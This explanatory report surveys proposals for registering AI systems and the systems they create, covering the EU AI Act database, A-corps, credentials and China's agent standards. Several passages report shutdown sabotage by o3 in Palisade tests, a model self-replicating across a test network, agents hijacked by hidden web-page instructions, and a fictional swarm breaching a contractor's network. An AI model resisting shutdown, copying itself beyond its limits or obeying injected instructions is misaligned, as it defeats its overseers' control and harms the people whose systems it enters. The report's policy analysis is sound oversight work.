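# Registering AI systems and the AI systems they create

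## What it would mean to register AI systems and the systems they create

A register of AI systems is an official or shared list that records each system's name, who is responsible for it and what is known about it. Governments have long kept such lists for companies, ships, vehicles and land. Since 2023, some lawyers, researchers and officials have proposed doing the same for AI. Because AI systems can start, copy and train other AI systems, some proposals would also require registration of any AI systems that a registered system creates, and would require updates to entries as the systems and the law change.

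### The terms, through one booking

Suppose a man in Leeds asks an assistant on his phone to book a week in Lisbon for under £900. The assistant is built around an AI model, a trained network that its maker stores as a file of numbers called weights. The maker has added software, standing instructions and tools (here, a web browser and a payment card), which together with the model make up an AI system. The same system can run on different models. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT could run on GPT-4 or on the older GPT-3.5.

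This system browses, sends messages and makes payments, so it is also an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more it acts directly in the world, over long periods and with little human instruction on how to proceed. The man is the agent's principal. The provider is the company that developed the assistant or sells it under its own name. Much of the literature also uses the term "deployer" for the organisation that runs a system for its users, whether or not that organisation built it. The airline, the hotel and the bank are counterparties.

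The running copy of an agent that holds one user's dates, budget and card details is one instance of that agent. Another user's copy is a separate instance, and the two may behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. Chan and colleagues even count a new instance whenever a user has a chatbot regenerate an answer.

To save time, the agent starts two more agents, called sub-agents, one to compare flights and one to write to hotels. If the second sub-agent reserves forty rooms instead of one, the hotel has only a message from a program that may have stopped running a minute after sending it.

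### How one AI system produces another

A descendant is any AI system produced from or by another, and there are three ways to get one.

An agent can start sub-agents while it works, as in the booking, by calling copies of itself or handing parts of the job to specialized agents. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues warn that each sub-agent is another system that can malfunction or be attacked, and that stopping the first agent may leave the others running. They also wrote that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A malicious user could tell one agent to run an influence campaign, and that agent could create a sub-agent for each person it targets.

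Another way to create an AI system is to copy an existing one. Variants include forking (a copy that then develops separately) and merging (a new system made from parts of two or more). Either a person or an agent can do this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 study by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. Each generation passed notes to the next, and the success rate for getting the model running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations. The researchers had made it trivial to break into each machine, so the result concerns what a model can do once inside.

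An AI system can train, modify or write another. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a system's weights and can change its behaviour, so Chan and colleagues would give the fine-tuned system a new identifier linked to the old one. An agent that writes a new system's code may share no weights with it, in which case the connection between them can be traced only if somebody records it.

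An AI system made by another AI system can have two kinds of parent, the model it was built from and the system that built it. Suppose an agent downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on the principal's old emails and uses it to answer correspondence. The new system's parents are the open model and the agent, and a register that recorded only one of these links would leave out the other parent.

### The strong proposal

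Taken as far as it will go, the idea has three parts:

1. Every AI system has an entry in the register.
2. Every descendant has an entry too, with a parentage record that names the systems from which it came.
3. Every entry stays in line with the rules in force, and changes when the system or the rules change.

This is best read as a limiting case, since the published schemes stop short of it at one point or another.

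The closest proposal to this is Blycha and colleagues' Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which gives an entry to every agent that acts in "consequential activity" and links it to an identified person or company. They want the entry made when the agent is created, because a later entry would not show who authorised the agent's earlier acts. An agent can create another only if the new one receives its own entry, filed under its creator's. The owner decides in advance how many descendants an agent may create, over how many generations, and on which models and machines, because agents replicate too fast for anyone to decide case by case.

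For the third part, a clause attached to the entry refers to the relevant statutes and court decisions, so the scheme does not rely on clerks to amend entries. Software running alongside the agent checks each act against the law then in force and records which version it applied. If the rules on package holidays changed on a Monday, the agent in Leeds would book under the new rules from that day. However, software can apply a legal rule mechanically only where someone has turned it into code, and according to the paper, most work of that kind is still at the pilot stage.

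The scheme has other limits. It covers only "consequential" agents, which leaves some out. The authors concede that it would not stop someone from copying a model with public weights onto hardware outside the register. The copy would be turned away only by banks, airlines and others that require agents to be registered. The authors list empirical validation among their open questions. Their company, Nooriam, maintains the protocols the design depends on, so they have a commercial interest in its adoption.

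Other schemes supply some of the parts. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that each company keep an inventory of every AI identity in its own operations, with an owner, a business purpose, a list of what the AI can reach and a date for the next review. That covers the first part and much of the third, inside one firm. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) deals with descent and involves no official register. An owner may clone an agent, fork one, derive one from a clean template or recombine several, and the child of parents A and B starts with permissions

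$$P_C \subseteq P_A \cap P_B \cap P_{\text{owner-approved}}$$

The child may do only what both parents could do and the owner has approved. If one parent can read mail and pay bills, and the other can read mail and edit files, their child can at most read mail.

There is also a case against requiring every AI system to be registered. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues doubt that a universal ID requirement is warranted, because it would burden users and put their privacy at risk, and its effects are uncertain. They would start with high-stakes settings such as large payments and healthcare, and would still let agents without an ID use services. It is also unclear what a universal requirement would cover. The EU's AI Act legally defines an AI system, but *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) quotes official guidelines acknowledging that "no automatic determination or exhaustive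 lists" of such systems are possible. The register would also grow with every conversation if each instance needed an entry.

### Registration, licensing, logging and labelling

Registering an AI system, in the plain sense, means supplying facts about it, whereas a licensing scheme also requires the developer to meet a standard. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a licensing scheme for the United States. A developer that wanted to train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations would first have to present plans for managing its risks, including a way to shut the system down, and could proceed only if it met the safety requirements.

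Chan and colleagues distinguish identifiers, which show whether an interaction involves agents and which ones, from activity logs, which record some of what an agent received and did, and from live monitoring, which can work without storing anything. In the Lisbon booking, a log would show that the sub-agent reserved forty rooms and the minute it did so, while the register would show which company to call. An investigator would want both, but a log intrudes much more on the principal's privacy, because a record of an agent running someone's errands is also a record of that person's life.

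Labels show people that they are dealing with AI or with something AI made. The AI Act already requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and a watermark can mark a picture as machine-made. Neither has to identify the system involved, but a label can include an identifier that links it to the system's entry in the register.

### From large models to single agents

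Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) put registration on the policy agenda in July 2023 with *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They complained that only the companies building the largest models knew what they were building or how they tested it. They therefore proposed that governments register models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially tell the government each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights. Those who made deceptive disclosures would face substantial penalties, at minimum removal from the register.

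They presented this as a light measure, with no other substantive requirements for the time being, and as a foundation for licensing if lawmakers later wanted it. A heavier provision would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, which would bind customers as well as developers. Under such a ban, registration differs from licensing only as long as the registrar must accept every complete and truthful application.

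Hadfield and colleagues expected most of those who complied to mean no harm. They argued that evaders would then stand out and merit a closer look. That holds only if someone can detect an unregistered model, which was plausible for a handful of very large training runs but is much less so for software that anyone can copy. *AI Model Registries* (2024) developed the idea of registration in detail, also for frontier models, and drew on registers in comparable industries.

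In their two 2024 papers on agent identifiers, Chan and co-authors shifted the focus from the model to the running instance, because instances of one system can have different users and do different things. Each ID would hold a unique code, half for the system and half for the instance. It would also contain or link to documentation of the system, past incidents, and the IDs of ancestors and descendants. To stop anyone from attaching a borrowed ID to another agent's message, the company running the agent would sign each output together with its ID. However, any later edit, even deleting a comma, would invalidate the signature. The ancestor links are even weaker, because a user can break one by manually copying the old conversation into a new instance. Chan and co-authors recommended only limited experiments.

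*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), with Hadfield now a co-author, supplements the ID with a link between an agent and a legal person and with certificates of an agent's properties. It leaves as a research question whether there should also be a register of certain agent IDs.

By 2026 officials had taken an interest. The EU had already passed a law for a database of high-risk systems, and Blycha and colleagues describe a draft Vietnamese law that would extend electronic identity to software and make the software linkable to its owner. In the United States the concern came from network security. According to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026), Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a conference in August that security policy had aimed to give each user the least possible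 access, whereas an agent needs broad access to work independently. He wanted to start with a common identity system and planned to begin pilots that autumn. The reporter paraphrased this as a "digital birth certificate" for agents, but Cossa was speaking of identity on government networks, which is much more limited than a public register.

### What a register would be for

Five aims recur in these proposals: tracing harm to someone who can be held responsible, warning or stopping affected systems, counting the systems that exist, letting counterparties check a system before dealing with it, and passing compliance duties from a parent system to its descendants. Each requires different things of a register entry, so a register may serve one aim well and another hardly at all.

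The hotel with forty reserved rooms needs a way to trace the sub-agent's message to a person or company. The name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when there is cause, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

Issuing warnings about AI systems and stopping them both depend on a record of which system created which. Serial numbers let a manufacturer recall a faulty product, but a fault in a model can also reappear in the agents built on it, so whoever issues the warning has to find those agents too. In Blycha and colleagues' design, cancelling an agent's credential, the signed proof of its authority, also cancels the credentials of the sub-agents beneath it.

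Counting AI systems doesn't require naming them, but it does require including every one, which may be harder. *Who Governs the Machine?* reports that most organisations lack a full inventory even of their own agents.

A counterparty that wants to check an agent before dealing with it needs a quick answer and proof that the register entry belongs to that agent. The usual comparison is with the certificates that let browsers warn users about insecure websites. But certificates can mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

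Some compliance duties pass down by a simple rule. A child can inherit its parents' limits, as in the formula above, and under the AI Act a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations for it. Test results do not carry over automatically, because fine-tuning can change how a system behaves. A safety evaluation of the parent may not hold for the child until someone repeats it.

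## Deciding what gets an entry and who must make it

Before anyone can register an AI system, someone has to decide what counts as one. Suppose a firm has trained one model and sells 40 agent products that run on it, including a travel booker, a tool that ranks job applicants and one that scores borrowers. Customers start 10,000 runs a day, and in each run the agent starts five sub-agents. The firm makes one entry if the register lists models and 40 if it lists products. If the register lists running instances, counting each agent and its sub-agents, the firm makes 10,000 × (1 + 5) = 60,000 new entries a day, or about 21.9 million a year.

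The number of instances also depends on how far the agents delegate. If each agent starts *b* others, and this continues for *d* generations, then *R* runs produce

$$N = R \cdot \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

instances. With *R* = 10,000, *b* = 5 and *d* = 1, that gives the 60,000 above. If the sub-agents each start five more, *d* is 2 and the total rises to 310,000 a day, although the firm has the same customers and has released nothing new.

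### What each unit shows and leaves out

At least six things could serve as the unit of registration. The table shows how many entries the invented firm would have to make under each, assuming that only the applicant ranker and the borrower scorer have uses that the law singles out.

| Unit | Entries | What a regulator learns | What a regulator misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | Whom to question or inspect | Which models and products exist |
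| Model | 1 | How the firm trained and tested it, and where a shared fault may lie | The tools and permissions that each product adds |
| System for a stated use | 2 | Where AI affects people's jobs and loans | Uses that the provider did not state |
| Agent product | 40 | What each product can do and who sells it | What a particular user told it to do |
| Running instance | 60,000 a day | Which copy acted, and for whom | How the system works, unless the entry links to the product |
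| Legal entity through which agents act | As many as owners set up | Who owns it and what assets it has | Which models and agents act through it |

Developers and models are the easiest to register because there are so few of them. Hadfield and colleagues proposed registering large models in 2023. If a model's entry lists all 40 products, that one entry is enough to show that a fault in the weights may affect all of them. But a regulator could not tell from the entry that the travel booker and the applicant ranker, which share those weights, can do very different kinds of harm.

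Registering each system for a stated use deals with that problem, and is broadly the EU's approach. Its weakness is that the provider states the use, but customers may use the system for something else. A customer could paste twenty CVs into the travel booker and ask for the best three, and no entry would cover that use. A register of agent products would at least include the travel booker, but a regulator still would not know that anyone was using it for hiring.

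Only a register of instances distinguishes one user's agent from another's, which an investigator may need to do after an incident. But most of the 21.9 million entries would describe agents that ran for a few minutes, and nearly all would repeat the same facts about the same 40 products. It makes more sense for the firm to keep the instance records and link them to the product's entry, as the two-part code in Chan and colleagues' design would allow. Governments approve each type of car once and also register each vehicle, but cars last for years and change hands.

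### Why AI systems are hard to count

Whichever unit a legislature picks, officials have to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an offer to speed up the home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service that runs on GPT-7, coordinate with the household's Alexa, and send small Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. The Qwen agents consult an outside mapping service called MeshBoost. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs show that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised the connection, but nobody claims it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

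The eighteen Claudes in the story could count as one AI agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues list six things that make agents hard to count, and the story contains most of them. Agents work in swarms, and models from different companies work together. Instances may last for seconds or for years. An agent can persist while someone replaces its weights, instructions and memory one after another. A copy may take all of the original's memory or only part of it. Finally, nobody can reliably read a system's goals from its weights, so observers have to infer them from behaviour, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

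How much this matters depends on the purpose of the count. Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" for the link between an AI's act and a responsible human. If a register only needs to establish that link, it can settle several of the six problems by setting rules. It can treat an updated agent as the same entry, just as a company stays the same company when its staff change, and it can give each copy a number. Cooperation between models from different companies is harder, because no numbering rule determines whose entry should cover an act that one firm's agent proposed, a second firm's reviewed and a third firm's carried out.

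They use "thick identity" to mean sorting AIs into lasting agents, each with its own coherent set of goals. They want this because users often cannot foresee or supervise what an agent does, and punishing the user then prevents little. They would instead have the law penalise the agent, for instance by taking assets it needs for its goals, and this works only if the penalty falls on the right agent.

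Their example is twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. So the correct count depends on the twins' goals, not their bodies. It is unclear how this applies to copies of a model. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their concern to their copies. The evidence is weak, since changing a prompt's wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

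### Registering a legal entity instead

Arbel and colleagues propose counting legal entities instead of AIs. Each entity would be an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold its master key and issue limited permissions to other AIs, so that one instance could inspect network settings without changing them and another could spend up to $100. A bank would check that a permission was genuine and covered the transaction, without needing to know whether two instances were the same agent. Anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp could not argue in its defence that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

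For the invented firm, this would make the number of register entries independent of the number of runs. If 3,000 customers each formed one A-corp, the register would have 3,000 entries, whether their agents started five sub-agents or five hundred.

The proposal is strongest on thin identity, because owners would have to disclose who they are when forming an A-corp. Delaware, by contrast, asks the founder of a limited liability company for the address of its registered office and the name and address of an agent who can receive legal papers, but not for the names of its owners. A later federal rule required many companies to report their owners, but according to Arbel and colleagues, companies created in the United States are currently exempt. Without owner disclosure, an A-corp register might give an investigator only a name and an address.

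Even with disclosure, an owner could put a risky agent into an A-corp that had almost no money. Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only what they have put in, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They argue that courts can already hold the owners of such underfunded entities liable in many cases, but they would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, saying they would be useful mostly for crime.

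The argument about thick identity is more speculative. AIs need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the managers of an A-corp would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their assets and disappear. In time, the survivors would behave like single agents that respond to fines. Competition eliminates badly run firms in a similar way, but the process takes repeated dealings, so it would do little to shape an A-corp that someone sets up for one job and empties the next day.

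The argument also depends on an AI having to buy its computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect that a copy that escaped its A-corp would struggle to find a seller. But a copy wouldn't need a seller if it could break into other people's machines, as the open model did on Anthropic's deliberately weak test network.

The proposed register would record each A-corp's existence, its owners, the keys that verify its credentials and, optionally, the limits on what its agents may do. If the invented firm found a fault in its model, nobody could tell from those facts which of the 3,000 A-corps were running it. The register would also need a field for models and products, and someone would have to update that field whenever an AI manager switched suppliers.

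*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) keeps the agent as the unit of registration but proposes three tiers. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and some legal protections, which are meant to encourage people to register voluntarily. Full registration also requires a bond (money set aside to cover harm) and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. A flight-comparison agent might need only the basic tier, while an agent that moves clients' savings might need the full one.

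Werbach would build the register on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single body controls, but Arbel and colleagues think a blockchain's distinctive features are, if anything, a drawback in a scheme meant to let the state trace owners. Werbach also expects insurance to sustain the scheme without government mandates, but Arbel and colleagues think it will eventually need them. Neither disagreement affects how many entries the register would need. Tiers make each entry less burdensome, but a legislature would still have to decide whether 60,000 instances a day each need a basic identifier or can share their product's.

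### The EU database

The EU's AI Act takes the system for a stated use as its unit. It has a list, Annex III, of sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing, and it generally treats a system intended for one of them as high-risk. Article 49, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, sets out who must register:

- The provider of a high-risk system registers itself and the system before putting it on the market or into service.
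- A provider that has concluded that its system is exempt under Article 6(3), for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, registers itself and the system too.
- A public authority registers its use of a high-risk system before it starts.

Private companies that use someone else's system do not register anything. A rejected applicant could therefore use the database to look up the invented firm's ranking tool, but not to find out whether a particular employer had used it. A city council that used the same tool would have to add its own entry.

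Annex VIII lists the contents of each kind of entry. As Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems* shows, the entry for a high-risk system starts with the name and contact details of the provider. It continues with those of anyone who files for the provider or represents it in the EU, followed by:

- the system's trade name and any other reference that identifies it;
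- its intended purpose, and the functions it supports;
- a short description of the data it uses and how it operates;
- its status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
- the details and a copy of any certificate from an outside assessor;
- the EU countries where it is available;
- the declaration in which the provider states that the system meets the Act's requirements;
- the instructions for use and, optionally, a link to more information.

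A public authority's entry has its own contact details, a link to the provider's entry and summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where relevant, on data protection. None of these fields records the model inside the system, the number of instances or the system's parents. People can therefore use the database to find out which sensitive uses exist and whom to contact about them, but it is of little use for tracing a fault from one system to others built on the same model.

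Under Article 71, the European Commission must set up and maintain the database, while providers and public authorities enter the data. Most of the data must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database, a provider proves its identity and then fills in one online form for each system.

Some of the most sensitive entries will not be public. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Even there, the entries contain less information than the public entry for a hiring tool. They leave out the description of the system's data and operation, the certificate details, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, and the police force or border agency does not have to add its impact assessments. Systems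 used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity supply, go into national registers instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, entries for systems on trial in real-world conditions are open only to the Commission and market surveillance authorities, unless the provider agrees to publication.

The registration requirement applies to a small share of AI systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act as a whole give an estimate from the drafting stage that 85% of AI systems would fall outside its rules. The remaining 15% includes systems that companies only have to label, so the share that needs an entry is even smaller.

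### The attempt to drop exempt systems

The EU nearly dropped the duty to register exempt systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing it as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could become a loophole.

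The objection is persuasive because the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Suppose the invented firm decides that its applicant ranker only tidies CVs for a human reader. If the tool has an entry in the database, a regulator or journalist can see that the firm has claimed the exemption and can question the claim. Otherwise, the regulator would first have to discover that the tool existed.

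Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament restored the duty in May 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported. The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But it deletes two fields from the entry: the provider's short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the list of EU countries where the system is available.

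The provider must still name the condition for exemption on which it relies. It must also write down its full assessment before release and give it to national authorities on request. The public will see that a provider has claimed the exemption and under which condition, but not its reasons. This makes doubtful claims harder for anyone outside government to challenge. It matters less to regulators, who can ask for the full assessment once they know which system to ask about.

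### When the EU duty starts

Reports conflict on whether companies already have to register because of how the law is worded. Under the amended *Article 113*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless an exception says otherwise. One exception, created by the Omnibus, delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It does not cover Article 49, which is in Section 5 of that chapter, or Article 71, which is in Chapter VIII. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore records that the duty to register "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026. Henning (2026) noted the same gap in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, a Euractiv article.

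However, the literal reading is problematic because Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk and when it is exempt, is in Section 1 and so does not yet apply to these uses. Until it does, providers arguably have no high-risk systems to register and no exemptions to claim. They would also find it hard to supply the declaration of conformity, which certifies that a system meets requirements in Section 2, because that section is postponed too.

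The European Commission's own pages support the later date. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the Annex III rules starting on 2 December 2027. Its general questions and answers list registration among the duties of high-risk providers and give the same date for those duties. Neither page gives a separate date for Article 49. Registration therefore probably becomes a practical obligation on 2 December 2027, though the earlier date is not clearly wrong.

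The database does not appear to be open. Henning reported in July 2026 that the Commission would not establish it until the second half of 2027. The confusion may come from a European Commission web page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, which describes itself as the official database and says that it "has been established". But the page is labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", and gives no launch date, so it looks like a trial version.

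Delay also reduces the number of systems the register will eventually contain. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the invented firm launches its applicant ranker in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes, it may never have to register the tool for private employers, while a rival that launches in January 2028 will have to. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned of "an incentive to put things on the market before the Act enters into force", especially for the riskier systems, which carry the most obligations.

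### China's filings

China's existing filing schemes for algorithms and generative AI instead select systems by whether they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Since 2022, companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that meet this test with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Rules from 2023 extended filing to generative AI services that meet the same test, which must also undergo a security assessment.

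In both cases the trigger is a service's possible influence on the public, whereas the EU looks at whether a system affects someone's job, loan or schooling. A popular chatbot with no sensitive use would probably need a filing in China but no entry in the EU database. A hiring tool sold only to employers would probably need an EU entry but no filing in China. The security assessment also makes China's generative AI scheme more like licensing than plain registration.

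### When no person designed the system

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to help its hiring team. The agent is told to get through applications faster, so it downloads an open model, trains it overnight on five years of hiring decisions and starts using it to rank candidates. Nobody at the retailer asked for the new system or knows it exists. If the law requires an entry for it, who must make the entry?

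Many descendants would not need their own entry. When an agent starts a sub-agent that is the same product with a new task, the product's entry can cover both. The AI Act also leaves out development work before a system goes into use, so if the agent trained 200 versions and kept one, at most that one would need an entry. The retailer's new tool does seem to need one, because Annex III covers ranking job applicants.

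The Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not quite fit this case. A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The agent is none of these. The retailer is a better candidate, since it arguably had the system developed through its agent, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. But the tool has no name or trademark. The Act also defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider set out in instructions or other documents, and nobody wrote any for this tool. A court could stretch the definitions to cover the retailer, but a legislature that wants AI-made systems in the register would do better to state explicitly who counts as their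 provider.

**The parent's operator.** One answer is to put the duty on whoever runs the agent that made the new system, in this case the retailer. It benefits from the tool, can switch it off, and has the records of what the agent did. But the retailer may not know the tool exists. Blycha and colleagues believe that agents are in use without approval inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that this does not excuse directors, who have a duty to maintain systems that report serious risks to them. Even an attentive retailer would struggle to register a tool before its first use if the agent built it overnight. The rule would work only with a technical block that kept new systems away from real applicants until someone had filed the entry.

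The same rule works badly for private individuals. If the man in Leeds has an agent that trains a small model to sort his email, he is its operator, but he won't file anything. The AI Act already exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties, and a similar exemption here would lose little.

The parent system's developer could be required to make the entry. Developers are far fewer than operators and understand the technology. A developer could build its agent to send a notice whenever it creates a new system, which would also help operators who were not paying attention. But the developer often can't see what the agent does on a customer's computers. It would not know whether the new model ranked job applicants or sorted invoices, and that use determines whether the model needs an entry.

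The retailer's tool has two parents, so it is also unclear which developer would be responsible for its entry. The maker of the open model may have published it years ago and never have heard of the retailer. Making either developer responsible would produce many entries with the purpose left blank. Requiring developers to build in the notice is more reasonable, because they can do that.

The duty to register could fall on **whoever first puts the descendant to use**. This rule is closest to the EU's existing trigger, and it works best when a system changes hands. Suppose the agent also posts its ranking model in a public repository, and a recruitment firm downloads it. The firm knows what it wants the model for, while the retailer doesn't know about the download. When the retailer uses the model itself, this rule gives the same result as the first one.

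Requiring a system's first user to register it fails when no person puts the system to use. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, copies itself there and keeps running, the only person involved is the computer's owner, who plainly shouldn't have to register the agent. If the first user is another agent, someone has to ask who operates that agent.

The most workable rule combines parts of all three. The parent's operator would have to register the descendant, unless another person or company knowingly took it over and so took on the duty. The developer would have to give the operator the notice it needs to comply. A-corps would lead to much the same result, since the owner of the A-corp whose credentials the descendant uses would be responsible for it. But if a descendant runs without credentials and nobody can find its operator, none of these rules will produce an entry until someone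 discovers the descendant.

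## Issuing an identifier and tying it to someone who answers for the agent

Once the law settles who must register an agent, the register can issue an identifier, a code for that agent's entry. Quoting the code doesn't prove that a program is the registered agent. Suppose the Leeds man's booking agent has the number 4471. Any other program can write "agent 4471" at the top of a message to a hotel, much as a thief can put another car's number plates on a van. The register would make matters worse if the hotel looked up 4471, found the man's name and billed him for a stranger's booking.

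A credential, a digitally signed statement, can prove to the hotel that the register issued the code to this program. How reliably the entry identifies a real person or company responsible for the program depends on how carefully someone checked the owner's identity at registration.

### How a credential works

Digital signatures use a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner of the pair keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make one. Below, Sign(*k*, *m*) is the signature on message *m* made with private key *k*.

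The process starts with registration, in which the man proves who he is to the register's operator, for instance with an electronic identity card. His agent generates a key pair, keeps the private key *a* and sends the operator the public key *A*. If the operator accepts a false name, every later check will still succeed, but it won't lead an investigator to him.

The operator then issues the credential. It writes a statement *c* and signs it with its own private key *r*:

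$$c = (4471,\ A,\ \text{permissions},\ \text{expiry date}), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}(r,\ c)$$

The credential consists of *c* and σ. The permissions might allow the agent to book travel for up to £900. If someone changes the limit to £9,000, σ no longer matches the statement.

When the agent contacts the hotel, it presents the credential. That can't be the whole of it, because the hotel now has a copy, which a dishonest employee could present elsewhere. So the hotel picks a random number *n* that it has never used before and sends it to the agent, which replies with

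$$s = \text{Sign}(a,\ (n,\ \text{hotel},\ \text{booking}))$$

Only a program that can use the private key *a* can produce *s*. A recording of an earlier reply is useless because *n* is new, and the hotel can't use the reply to pose as the agent to another business because the message contains the hotel's name.

The hotel now checks σ with the operator's public key and *s* with the agent's. It also confirms that the booking falls within the permissions and that the credential has not expired. The hotel must already have the operator's public key from a source it trusts. Browsers come with the public keys of the organisations that certify websites, and hotels would need something similar.

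Revocation, the cancelling of a credential, is awkward because the news has to reach every business that might accept it. If someone steals the man's computer, the credential on it still has a valid signature, and the hotel will accept it until it learns of the theft. The operator can publish a list of cancelled credentials for the hotel to download from time to time, let the hotel check each credential with the operator as it comes in, or issue credentials that soon expire. If credentials last one hour, a thief can use a stolen one for an hour at most, but the operator has to issue 24 a day to every agent that runs continuously, or 24 million a day for a million agents. Checking each credential stops a thief soonest, but unlike a published list, it shows the operator which businesses each agent deals with and when.

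Credentials have a further weakness when the holder is software. The chip in an identity card is built so that its private key never leaves it, but an agent's key may sit in an ordinary file. Anyone who copies the agent can then copy the key too, and no counterparty can tell the two agents apart. The man could prevent this copying by keeping the key in a separate device or service that signs on the agent's behalf, but this would not help if an attacker misled the agent. If the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, it signs the attacker's booking and every check succeeds. The signature shows whose agent sent the request, while the permissions limit the loss, in this case to £900. For the same reason, sub-agents need their own credentials or a restricted version of their parent's.

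### China's identity codes

China has gone furthest in writing these steps down. On 8 May 2026, the internet regulator, the national planning commission and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates. Under the policy, officials are to "explore" platforms on which agents would have digital identities, declare their capabilities and find one another. The platforms would also hold information about each agent's developer, deployment, interfaces and compliance certificates.

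The policy sorts agents by where they are used. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the policy relies mainly on companies' self-assessment, reporting and the rules of the platforms that distribute agents. It also calls for verifiable records of what agents do in important settings, possibly on a blockchain. Under the policy, users must keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

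The technical detail followed on 26 June in a seven-part standard on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state broadcaster's report that the standard would bring all AI agents under a unified identity system. That describes the ambition better than the current rules. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that the seven parts are guiding technical documents. Companies may follow them, but the documents do not themselves require it.

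The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the seven parts, which more than 70 companies helped write. One sets out the overall architecture, another covers identity codes, and a third covers registration, accounts, credentials and authentication. The other four cover how agents describe their capabilities, find each other, interact and use outside tools.

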